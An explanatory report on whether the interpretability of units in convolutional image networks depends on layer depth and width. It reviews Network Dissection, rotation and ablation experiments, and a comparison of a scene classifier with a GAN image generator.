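# How the depth and width of a convolutional layer relate to the interpretability of its units

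## Units, depth, width and what it means for a unit to be interpretable

A convolutional neural network is a computer model for recognising images. It passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, until the last layer outputs a label such as "dog" or "kitchen". Training, rather than a programmer, sets the rules each layer applies, by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the labels are mostly right. In a trained network, researchers find some parts that respond to something a person can name, such as a wheel or a striped texture, and others that respond to nothing anyone has managed to describe. Since 2017, several groups have measured whether the chance of finding a nameable part depends on a layer's position in the network and on how many parts the layer has.

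### What a convolutional layer computes

A convolutional layer compares small patches of its input with stored patterns. The University of Minnesota's *Lecture 7 Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a typical example, in which the input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A filter is a block of 75 weights, five pixels on each side and three colours deep. To apply the filter at one place, the computer multiplies each weight by the image number under it, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The resulting number tends to be large where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. The computer then slides the filter one pixel along and repeats. A window of five pixels fits into a row of 32 at 28 places, so the filter produces a grid of 28 by 28 numbers, called its activation map.

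A layer holds many filters, and each makes its own map. One such map is a channel of the layer's output. The next layer takes the whole stack of channels as its input, so each of its filters has to reach through all of them. The textbook chapter *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* has an example small enough to check by hand. The input has two channels, and the filter has a two-by-two window for each. At the top left corner the first channel contributes 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19 and the second 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37, so the first number of the output map is 56. The other three positions give 72, 104 and 120. In general, if $x_i$ is input channel $i$ and $W_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and bias of filter $c$, the activation of channel $c$ at position $(u,v)$ is

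$$A_c(u,v) = b_c + \sum_i \sum_{a,b} W_{c,i,a,b}\, x_i(u+a,\, v+b),$$

usually with a simple nonlinear step afterwards, such as setting negative values to zero.

The weights $W_c$ are the same at every position, so a channel detects the same pattern across the whole image and can be treated as one unit. Many experiments also need one number per image rather than a grid. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, follow the common practice of averaging the map over space. This discards the location of the response, and a strong response in one corner can give the same average as a weak one everywhere.

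Treating channels as units is a choice. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows any function that turns an input into one number to count as a unit, including weighted mixtures of several channels. The textbook chapter warns that training optimises channels to be jointly useful, so an edge detector may be a direction in the space of all channels rather than a single channel. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested this on AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, by replacing the 256 channels of the last one with 256 random mixtures of them (a mathematical rotation, which preserves all the information in the layer). The number of different concepts matched by at least one unit fell by 80%. In that layer, channels were therefore far better places to look for interpretable units than arbitrary directions, but the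 result leaves open whether some carefully chosen directions would be better still.

### Depth and width

Layer depth is a layer's position between input and output. To compare networks of different lengths, researchers rescale it to a relative depth, which runs from 0 at the first layer they analyse to 1 at the last. This measure is slightly imprecise because some networks compute several layers in parallel. Layer width is the number of units in a layer, which for a convolutional layer is the number of channels. Relative width compares a layer with the others in the same network. For example, AlexNet's widest convolutional layers have 384 channels, which would be narrow at the end of most later networks.

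"Depth" and "width" have other uses in the same literature. Stanford's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* use "width" for the horizontal extent of a layer's output and "depth" for its number of channels, which this report calls "width".

Depth and width usually increase together, as they do in ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. ResNet comes in several lengths, and the three longest have four stages built from blocks of three convolutional layers.

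| Stage | Map size | Channels at the output | Blocks in ResNet-50 | Blocks in ResNet-101 | Blocks in ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 6 | 23 | 36 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In many convolutional networks, the number of channels doubles each time the sides of the map halve. He and colleagues made this a design rule because it keeps the computing time per layer steady. The later layers in such a network are also wider, so a difference in interpretability between early and late layers could come from either depth or width. The pattern has exceptions. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 channels, and inside each ResNet block the first two layers are only a quarter as wide as the third.

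The table also shows that a larger network doesn't necessarily have wider layers. ResNet-152 uses about three times as many operations per image as ResNet-50 (11.3 billion against 3.8 billion), but all of the increase comes from additional layers, and no stage is wider. A finding about "bigger networks" may therefore not apply to wider layers.

### What a unit can respond to

A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, such as an edge, fur or a wheel. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The standard example of a polysemantic unit, repeated in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025), is one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed cause is superposition, in which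 a layer represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions, so that each unit helps represent several. If so, adding units should reduce this sharing, which is the main theoretical reason to expect width to affect interpretability.

It is hard to define when concepts are "unrelated". Bau and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that responds to horses and dogs. They classify it as a unit that generalises over concepts, but someone else might well call it polysemantic. The same group includes a unit that responds to white ellipsoids and jets, which share a shape and colour that few people would have thought to name.

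### Three ways of testing a unit

A unit is interpretable if a person can name or predict its response, but a definition must also specify how to check this.

Bau and colleagues test whether a unit is interpretable by matching it to labelled concepts. They assembled images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes, mostly at the level of individual pixels. People supplied the labels, except for the eleven colour names, which a program assigned to every pixel. For each unit, they find the image regions where it is most active and measure how well those regions overlap with each concept. A unit counts as a concept detector if its best overlap passes a set threshold.

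Intersection over union measures overlap as the area where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of the two holds. Oikarinen and colleagues explain the choice with a toy case that uses whole images instead of regions. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit is active for the first three only. The share of active images that contain the concept is 1 for "animal" as well as for "pet". The share of the concept's images on which the unit is active is 1 for "dog" and "cat" as well as for "pet". Intersection over union gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33, which is the order one would want. It was one of five measures, out of the 18 they tested, that passed both of their sanity checks. Its weakness is that a unit that tracks something clear to a person scores badly if that thing is missing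 from the dictionary of concepts.

Another approach asks people to predict the unit's response instead of using the list. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, show a participant nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant then sees two new images and has to pick the one that activates the unit more strongly. The explanatory images can be dataset exemplars, real images taken from the extremes of the unit's responses, or feature visualizations, which a computer synthesises by repeatedly altering a starting image to increase the unit's activation. The share of correct answers is the unit's human interpretability score, and guessing gives 0.5.

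*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, similarly defines the value of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. People choosing between two images without exemplars would presumably guess and be right about half the time, so a score of 0.8 would correspond to a gain of about 0.3.

This test needs no vocabulary, and it measures something close to understanding. But it is lenient, because a person who thinks the pets unit responds to animals in general will still pick the dog over the empty beach. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the two-image task closely related to AUC, the probability that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it. AUC is one of the measures that failed their checks. The test is also expensive because participants must be paid, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced them with a model of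 image similarity. The resulting Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) estimates how well people would have done.

The remaining approach measures how varied a unit's top images are. Gupta and Kumar collect the 50 image patches that activate a channel most and use CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, to map each patch to a point in a space where similar content lies close together. They then check how the points cluster. A single tight cluster suggests that the channel responds to one feature, while several distinct clusters suggest polysemanticity. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes two scores from a unit's example images in much the same way. "Clarity" measures how easy it is to see a common theme in the examples, and "polysemanticity" measures whether they contain several distinct meanings. Such scores are easy to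 compute, but they depend on which images the similarity model places close together.

These tests can give different results for the same unit. If the dictionary contains "dog" and "cat" but not "pet", the matching test finds a partial overlap between the pets unit and "dog". People shown the unit's exemplars would probably predict its responses very well. A clustering test might find separate clusters of dogs and cats and classify the unit as polysemantic. None of these results is wrong, so two studies may disagree about depth or width because they used different tests.

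### Count, share and average

Disagreement also arises in moving from units to layers, because layers can be compared by either the number or the share of their units that are interpretable. Bau and colleagues had people judge the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In the fourth convolutional layer 258 of 384 units were interpretable, and in the fifth 194 of 256. The fourth layer therefore had more interpretable units, but the fifth had a higher share, 76% against 67%.

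The same thing happens between networks. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted the unique detectors in a layer, which is the number of different concepts its units detect, with each concept counted once. ResNet had the most unique detectors of the five architectures they compared, but VGG had the most relative to the number of units in the layer. VGG's last convolutional layers have 512 channels, while ResNet's final stage outputs 2,048. A wider layer has more chances to contain a detector for any given concept, but its count is also divided by a larger number of units.

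Widening a layer can raise one summary measure of interpretability and lower another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has 100 units, of which 60 are interpretable, and that a version with 300 units has 120 interpretable ones. The count doubles, but the share drops from 60% to 40%. If interpretable units score 0.95 with human participants and the rest score 0.55, the average score also falls, from 0.79 to 0.71. If the extra detectors only duplicate concepts already covered by the narrow layer, the number of unique detectors stays the same. Which figure matters depends on how one plans to use the layer. The share matters to someone who picks a unit at random and hopes to make sense of it, whereas someone looking for a wheel detector cares whether the layer has one.

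Wide layers dominate an average taken over all the units in a network. The outputs of ResNet-50's 16 blocks have 15,104 channels in total, and 12,288 of them are in the last two stages. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel dealt with this in their human study by drawing a layer at random and then a unit within it.

They could test only 84 units per model, so the sampling matters. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examined how best to allocate a limited number of human judgements, using 80 neurons from DINOv2, a vision model that is not convolutional. In simulations on subsets of the data, adding neurons brought the estimate towards the full-data score of 0.556 faster than adding images or trials per neuron. Extra images and trials improve the estimate only for the neurons already chosen, so making the sample more representative of the model requires testing more neurons. The same should hold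 for the channels of a convolutional layer.

### What designers could do with an answer

If late layers were reliably more interpretable, someone inspecting a network would know where to start. A designer could also plan for interpretability before training by choosing wide layers, if those were reliably more interpretable. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel take their results as a hint that width helps, and suggest widening layers rather than adding more of them as one way to make a model more interpretable.

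The computation in a convolutional layer grows with the number of its input channels multiplied by the number of its output channels, so doubling the width throughout a network roughly quadruples the arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues point out that the extra units improve accuracy only marginally, which is one reason researchers had explored width so little. Gains in interpretability would therefore have to justify most of the extra computation.

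## Network Dissection: counting concept detectors layer by layer and network by network

Network Dissection, the matching test devised by Bau and colleagues, scores each unit on how well it outlines a single concept in photographs. Zhou and colleagues extended it to more networks and training conditions in a longer version of the paper. Because the scoring is automatic, the group could count concept detectors across whole layers and compare networks too large for human raters to go through.

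### How the method scores a unit

The labels come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which the group built by merging five existing image collections. It contains 63,305 images, according to the slides *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations* by Zhou, Bau and colleagues. Its 1,197 concepts fall into six categories: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to two categories. A pixel can carry several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

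For each unit $k$, the computer runs every Broden image through the network and records the activation map. It then sets a threshold $T_k$ that the unit's activation $a_k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in all images:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.$$

Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit whose numbers are generally large gains no advantage. The map is much coarser than the image (13 by 13 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer), so the computer enlarges it to the size of the labels, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, the overlap score is

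$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

where the bars count pixels. The sums cover only images with at least one label from the same category as $c$, because some of the merged collections have no texture labels, for example. A unit is a detector for $c$ if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit keeps the one with the highest score. The group then summarises a layer by its number of unique detectors.

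Here is a small example with invented numbers, for a unit and the concept "lamp":

| Image | Active pixels | Lamp pixels | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom with a lamp | 30 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Kitchen with a white vase | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Office with a lamp the unit misses | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 90 | 20 | 110 |

The score is 20/110, or about 0.18. The false alarm in the kitchen and the miss in the office both lower it. Without them it would be 20/50, or 0.4. Still, 0.18 is high for a real unit. One of the car detectors in AlexNet's last convolutional layer scores 0.13, and the best bus and airplane detectors in the largest networks score a little over 0.25.

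The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a unit's mask and a concept cover equal areas, they need to share only a thirteenth of their pixels to reach it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the group for setting the cut-off so low without explaining why. Zhou and colleagues had already said that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. If so, the comparisons between networks are more reliable than the absolute counts.

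The word "detector" also overstates what these units do. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) took a few units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had classed as object detectors and tested how well each indicated whether its object was present. The units missed many images that contained the object or responded to many that didn't. In the counts below, a "car detector" is therefore a unit whose strongest responses fall on cars more than on anything else in Broden, and it may not identify cars reliably.

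The 0.5% threshold also limits the scores of broad concepts. The mask covers about one pixel in 200, so a concept that covers a fraction $p$ of all pixels (with $p$ above 0.005) can score at most $0.005/p$, even if the mask lies entirely inside it. A colour that fills more than an eighth of all pixels therefore can't pass 0.04. Zhou and colleagues chose the tight threshold because, with a looser one, a unit for paintings and a unit for horses both matched "brown" best, which is true of each but uninformative. But the choice favours specific concepts over broad ones, and so probably favours the later layers, where units for objects are more common.

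### The five layers of AlexNet

To check the method, the group had people judge the units of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, three raters had written phrases after seeing the image patches that activated it most. The group kept the most common phrase, or the one its writer was most confident about if the raters disagreed. Other raters then said whether the phrase was valid, and a unit counted as interpretable if they validated its phrase. Finally, raters judged Network Dissection's label for each interpretable unit without knowing whether a person or a program had chosen it.

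| Layer | Units | Interpretable | Share | Colours and textures | Parts, objects and scenes | Interpretable units with a good automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 59% | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 49% | 98 | 26 | 56% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 64% | 108 | 137 | 54% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 67% | 91 | 158 | 59% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 76% | 35 | 151 | 71% |

(The few remaining units respond to materials.)

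The share of interpretable units rises with depth, except for a dip at conv2. The dip may not mean much, because conv1 has so few units that ten fewer interpretable ones there would have removed it.

AlexNet is a useful test case because its layers don't steadily get wider. Conv5 has the highest share of concept detectors although it is a third narrower than conv4. Conv2 and conv5 have the same width, but their shares are 49% and 76%, so the number of units in the layer can't explain the difference. Conv3 and conv4 also have the same width, and their shares are nearly equal. These comparisons are reasonable evidence that a layer's position matters within AlexNet, but they cover only that network.

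The trend also depends on what the raters have to decide. The descriptions come from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), in which workers saw the 60 images that activated a unit most, each showing only the active region. The worker named the common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. In every layer examined, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images, both in the scene network and in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects. By that criterion, interpretability hardly varies with depth. Perhaps people find the themes of later units more convincing as descriptions, even though those themes don't fit the units' top images much more consistently.

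The kinds of concept that units detect change much more clearly with depth. Colour and texture detectors make up 96% of the interpretable units in conv1 but 18% in conv5. The number of object detectors goes from 2 in conv1 to 22, 109, 127 and finally 114 in conv5. The 114 are a larger share of their layer than the 127 in conv4, because conv5 has fewer units. Zhou and colleagues found the same shift when they ran the automatic method on selected layers of VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, where the higher layers again had more object and scene detectors. There is therefore good evidence that later layers respond to more complex things, but weaker evidence that more of their units are interpretable.

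An automatic count can rise with depth partly because the label vocabulary suits later layers better. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted the Network Dissection label for only 37% in conv1, against 71% in conv5 (last column of the table). Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's colour and texture labels adequately describe only a minority of the interpretable conv1 units. The share of all units that people could interpret rises from 59% in conv1 to 76% in conv5. The share that are interpretable and also have a good automatic label, which is the product of the two percentages in each row, rises from 22% to 54%.

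Human raters may have a milder version of the same bias. A second group accepted 82% of the human-written phrases in conv1 and 91% in conv5. People seem to agree more easily on an object name such as "lamp" than on a description of a texture.

### The last layers of five architectures

The group compared whole networks using only the last convolutional layer of each, where most of the detectors for high-level concepts are. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. DenseNet, which feeds each layer's output to many later layers, appears only in the extended version. The ResNet had 152 layers and the DenseNet 161, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that deeper architectures seem to be more interpretable. However, VGG had the most unique detectors relative to the layer's width.

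The group's counts of object detectors show why the measures disagree. The counts come from the slides and from a workshop paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*. The two sources agree on which training set each count belongs to. The counts cover only objects, so the totals for all six categories would be higher. The percentages and ratios are based on the widths of the two layers, 256 and 2,048 units.

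| Trained on | Network | Object detectors | Share of units | Different objects | Different objects per 100 units | Detectors per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | AlexNet | 81 | 32% | 40 | 15.6 | 2.0 |
| Places | ResNet | 774 | 38% | 84 | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 49 | 19% | 21 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 858 | 42% | 75 | 3.7 | 11.4 |

On Places, ResNet's last layer is eight times as wide as AlexNet's and has almost ten times as many object detectors, so the share of its units that detect an object is only slightly higher. It detects roughly twice as many different objects, which means the number of different objects per unit is almost three quarters lower. Most of the additional detectors are duplicates. According to the 2023 critique, up to 37 ResNet units detect airplanes.

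The training set changes these comparisons. For networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet's share is more than twice AlexNet's. Both networks detect more different objects after training on Places than on ImageNet, but ResNet has more detectors in total after training on ImageNet. ImageNet's categories include many dog breeds, and dog detectors are the most common kind in both networks trained on it.

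The same critique states that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the 0.04 cut-off, which is hard to reconcile with 774 object detectors among 2,048 units. Its other criticism is that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. This is more consistent with the counts, because a layer can have hundreds of detectors that together cover only a small part of Broden's concepts.

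Zhou and colleagues prefer the number of unique detectors as their main measure because it captures how diverse the detected concepts are, but they acknowledge that it might favour large networks. Dividing this number by the layer's width favours narrow layers instead. Broden has 1,197 concepts, so a layer of 2,048 units can have at most 58 unique detectors per 100 units, while a layer of 512 could reach 100.

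Neither version of the ranking separates depth from width. ResNet-152 is far deeper than AlexNet, but its last layer is also far wider, so depth, width, or both could explain the order of the architectures. The group did test width separately by widening AlexNet.

Training can also matter about as much as architecture. With the same layers, AlexNet detects 21 objects when trained on ImageNet and 40 when trained on Places. The ratio between AlexNet and ResNet on Places is nearly the same. The group also tested networks, almost all built on AlexNet, that learned without human labels from tasks such as putting shuffled image pieces in order. These had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour.

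### The rotation test

We would learn little about a layer from its detector count if random mixtures of its units were just as meaningful as the units themselves, as earlier researchers had reported. The 80% drop in unique detectors after the random rotation of AlexNet's conv5 contradicts that finding. To see whether the loss was gradual, Bau and colleagues applied fractional powers $Q^\alpha$ of a rotation matrix $Q$, where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the units unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ is the full rotation. The number of unique detectors fell as $\alpha$ increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 (a later Places collection with 365 kinds of scene) and the other on ImageNet, and interpretability fell in both.

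Because the rotation loses no information, later layers can undo it. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output and $g$ is the rest of the network, the original computes $g(f(x))$. After the rotation the layer outputs $Qf(x)$, and a network that first applies the reverse rotation $Q^T$ gives exactly the same answers:

$$g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x)).$$

The later layers can also learn to work with rotated input. When Zhou and colleagues retrained them from scratch, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Two networks can therefore have the same depth and width and nearly the same accuracy while one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. ResNet and AlexNet may represent similar features, and ResNet's twofold lead in detectors may come from how well those features line up with its units.

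In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) suggest that training lines features up with units because of ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero. ReLU acts on each channel separately, so swapping two channels before or after it gives the same result. Replacing them with their sum and difference generally doesn't. If the channels have the values 3 and −1, doing this before ReLU gives 2 and 4. Doing it afterwards gives 3 and 3, because ReLU has already turned the −1 into 0. A later layer can compensate for reordered or rescaled channels, but in general it can't undo a mixture once ReLU has acted on it. Without ReLU it could undo almost any mixture, so there would be no particular reason for training to line features up with channels.

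Godfrey and colleagues tested this by rotating layers at the ends of the blocks in three networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the share of interpretable units fell, as it had in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 they trained without the ReLU at the end of each block, it didn't fall. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks that ReLU, it rose. Even before rotation, the two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer units that matched a concept. Anyone comparing detector counts in ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt would therefore partly be measuring the effect of the final ReLU, and could easily mistake it for an effect of depth or width.

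Where units align with concepts, the alignment matters to the network's decisions. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off units one at a time. Removing a unit for beds from a scene-trained AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing random directions did less damage to particular classes. This makes it harder to dismiss the detectors as coincidental matches with a long list of labels.

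Random mixtures are a weak comparison, though. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (2025) learned 512 directions in ResNet-18, a shorter ResNet whose last layer has 512 units. Network Dissection classed 407 of the directions as interpretable, covering 269 concepts. Well-chosen directions can therefore be highly interpretable too, and counting only units misses them.

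### Batch normalization and dropout

Many modern networks use batch normalization, which speeds up training by shifting and rescaling each channel's values to keep their average and spread steady. Bau and colleagues added it to every convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell markedly. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because three AlexNets that started from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors.

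The group suggests that batch normalization evens out the scales of the channels, which makes it easier for the network to rotate its features away from the units during training. The effect would then resemble that of the random rotation. This is a conjecture, and batch normalization doesn't itself mix channels. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that removing a single unit did less damage to any one class in an AlexNet with batch normalization than in one without it. This is consistent with the conjecture, since the information about a class seems to be spread over more units.

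They saw a stronger version of this with dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Applying it to half the channels of conv5 at a time sharply reduced the number of interpretable units in that layer, while single units in conv4 became more important to particular classes. Changing how one layer trains can therefore shift specialised units to another layer, which would look like a depth effect to someone who examined only the finished network.

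Batch normalization complicates the architecture ranking because ResNet and DenseNet have it built in, while AlexNet and the original VGG don't. If it lowers detector counts in large networks as it does in AlexNet, then ResNet came first even though batch normalization lowered its count, and the combined benefit of its depth and width is larger than the ranking suggests. However, an experiment on AlexNet can't establish how large the effect is in ResNet. A fair comparison would need networks that differ only in depth or width.

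### Units that match no label

The main objection to Network Dissection is that it scores a unit as uninterpretable if the unit's concept is missing from Broden. Zhou and colleagues raise this problem themselves, giving "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that people recognise but rarely name. Very specific units have a similar problem, since one that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would overlap too little with "chair" to pass. The group replied that future versions of Broden would have a larger vocabulary. That would help with words Broden lacks, though it's harder to see how a list of English words could cover concepts that have no word.

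Later researchers have mostly replaced the hand-made labels. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a model that outlines objects automatically. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (2024) describes CLIP-Dissect, a method that chooses each unit's label from the 20,000 most common English words and needs no annotated images. But it matches words to whole images and doesn't check where in the image the unit responds.

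La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, tested the objection more directly. They used a model that can outline any concept a user types in, and allowed explanations that combine up to three concepts, such as "cat or dog, and white". One unit in a scene-trained ResNet-18 appeared to respond to shop windows, which their labelled dataset had no label for. The best available explanation was "trade name", with an overlap of 0.093. When they added the missing concepts, the explanation changed to include them and the overlap rose. This confirms that a missing label can lower the score of an understandable unit, and shows that a unit can pass the cut-off with a label that is only close to correct.

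The explanations also depend on whether the outlines come from people or an automatic method. For the units' strongest responses, explanations based on human and automatic labels shared only 56% of their concepts. Many of the disagreements were near misses, such as "CD player" against "video player". In others, the images had an obvious common pattern that neither set of labels could express.

The opposite error, labelling units with concepts absent from the network's training data, can be worse. La Rosa and Gilpin used a dataset of everyday scenes to explain the units of a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species. Some units matched "pool table" with an overlap of 0.328, although the training data contained no pool tables. That score is higher than almost any detector's in the original study. In a survey of 100 people, explanations from this mismatched dataset averaged 1.51 out of 5 for relevance,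 while explanations with a vocabulary suited to birds averaged 4.30. For the scene-trained network, where the human labels fitted the task, the corresponding averages were much closer, at 3.13 and 3.34.

The original comparisons used scene and object networks with a dictionary of scenes and objects, so the missing words probably did limited harm to the ranking of last layers. They probably did more harm in the early layers, because most units in conv1 and conv2 respond to visual patterns, and the human ratings of AlexNet suggest that Broden's labels fit worst there. La Rosa and Gilpin tested only last convolutional layers, and they report that current outlining models still handle visual patterns badly.

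## A classifier and an image generator compared, and why depth might matter

In the classifiers that Network Dissection covered, units for objects become more common in later layers. A late layer of a classifier comes after many layers of computation, but it is also far from the pixels and close to the labels. An image generator helps to separate these factors because it works in the opposite direction and ends with the pixels. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (PNAS, 2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues dissected one classifier and one image generator.

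### The scene classifier

The classifier was a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The group dissected all 13 of its convolutional layers, which are arranged in five blocks and named conv1_1 to conv5_3, but not the three fully connected layers that follow. The scoring differed a little from the original method. Each unit's mask covered the top 1% of its activations instead of the top 0.5%, and the concept list had 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. The cut-off for a match was still 0.04.

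Most object detectors appeared in the last convolutional layers. Units in conv5_3 matched the most different objects, and units two layers earlier matched the most different parts. The table shows both layers, along with the generator layer that matched the most objects and parts.

| Layer | Units | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, conv5_1 | 512 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
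| Classifier, conv5_3 | 512 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| Generator, layer5 | 512 | 19 | 41 | 1 | 6 |

The classifier's figures count unique detectors, so they don't measure the share of units that are interpretable. (The group describes the generator's figures as numbers of units, but several units match "oven" and "chair", so these are probably unique detectors too.) Still, conv5_1 and conv5_3 have the same width and 14 by 14 map, so neither width nor map size can explain why the number of objects nearly doubles between them.

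The network was trained only on scene labels, but one unit in conv5_3 responds to airplanes, presumably because they help to identify airfields and hangars. A simple threshold on this unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy (chance is 50%) on ImageNet photographs, which were not in its training data.

The group set some of these units to zero to test whether the network uses them. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top 20, it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed (53.3% to 52.6%). When the group kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, ski resort accuracy was still 77.7%. Results were similar for the other classes, with removal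 of a class's 20 most important units leaving an average accuracy of 53.0% at recognising that class.

### The image generator

The generator was a Progressive GAN trained to generate pictures of kitchens. In a GAN, or generative adversarial network, one network produces images from random numbers while another learns to tell them from photographs. The generator's 15 convolutional layers turn 512 random numbers into an image of 256 by 256 pixels, starting from a 4-by-4 map and repeatedly doubling its height and width. A unit in a generator can't detect an object because the picture doesn't exist yet, so the group compared each unit's map with the objects in the finished picture.

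Object and part units were most common in the middle of the network, with a peak at layer5. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) had found the same pattern in a generator of living rooms. The generator's first layer had almost no units that matched objects, apart from two that tended to activate on the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many, and from layer 10 onwards the units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

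Width can't explain the rise, because the kitchen generator's first six layers all have 512 units. It might explain some of the decline, because the later layers get steadily narrower, down to 32 units in layer14, and a layer with fewer units has fewer chances to match different concepts. Narrowing alone less easily explains why edges and colours replace objects.

When the group switched off the 20 units in layer4 that best matched trees in a generator of church scenes, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, but almost never to the sky or to trees. In *GAN Dissection*, switching off 20 units in a generator of conference rooms removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. The paper suggests that the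 generator has learned to treat chairs as an essential part of a conference room.

### Three meanings of depth

If depth means the number of layers already computed, the number of objects peaks at layer 13 of 13 in the classifier but at layer 5 of 15 in the generator. The rule that later layers have more object units therefore holds for these classifiers, but not for convolutional networks in general.

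Distance from the pixels is a better explanation. Object units peak 13 convolutions after the pixels in the classifier and 10 convolutions before them in the generator. The feature maps at both peaks also have the same resolution, with one position for every 16 pixels along each side of the image. But the generator's first layer is even further from the pixels and has almost no object units, so distance alone isn't enough to produce them.

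Perhaps object units are most common partway through a network. The classifier doesn't contradict this, because three more layers follow conv5_3, its last convolutional layer. The peak at conv5_3 might seem to be at the end only because the analysis stopped there.

The generator had no labels for its layers to be close to, so object units can clearly emerge without them. Further conclusions from this comparison call for caution, since the two networks also differ in their training images and architecture.

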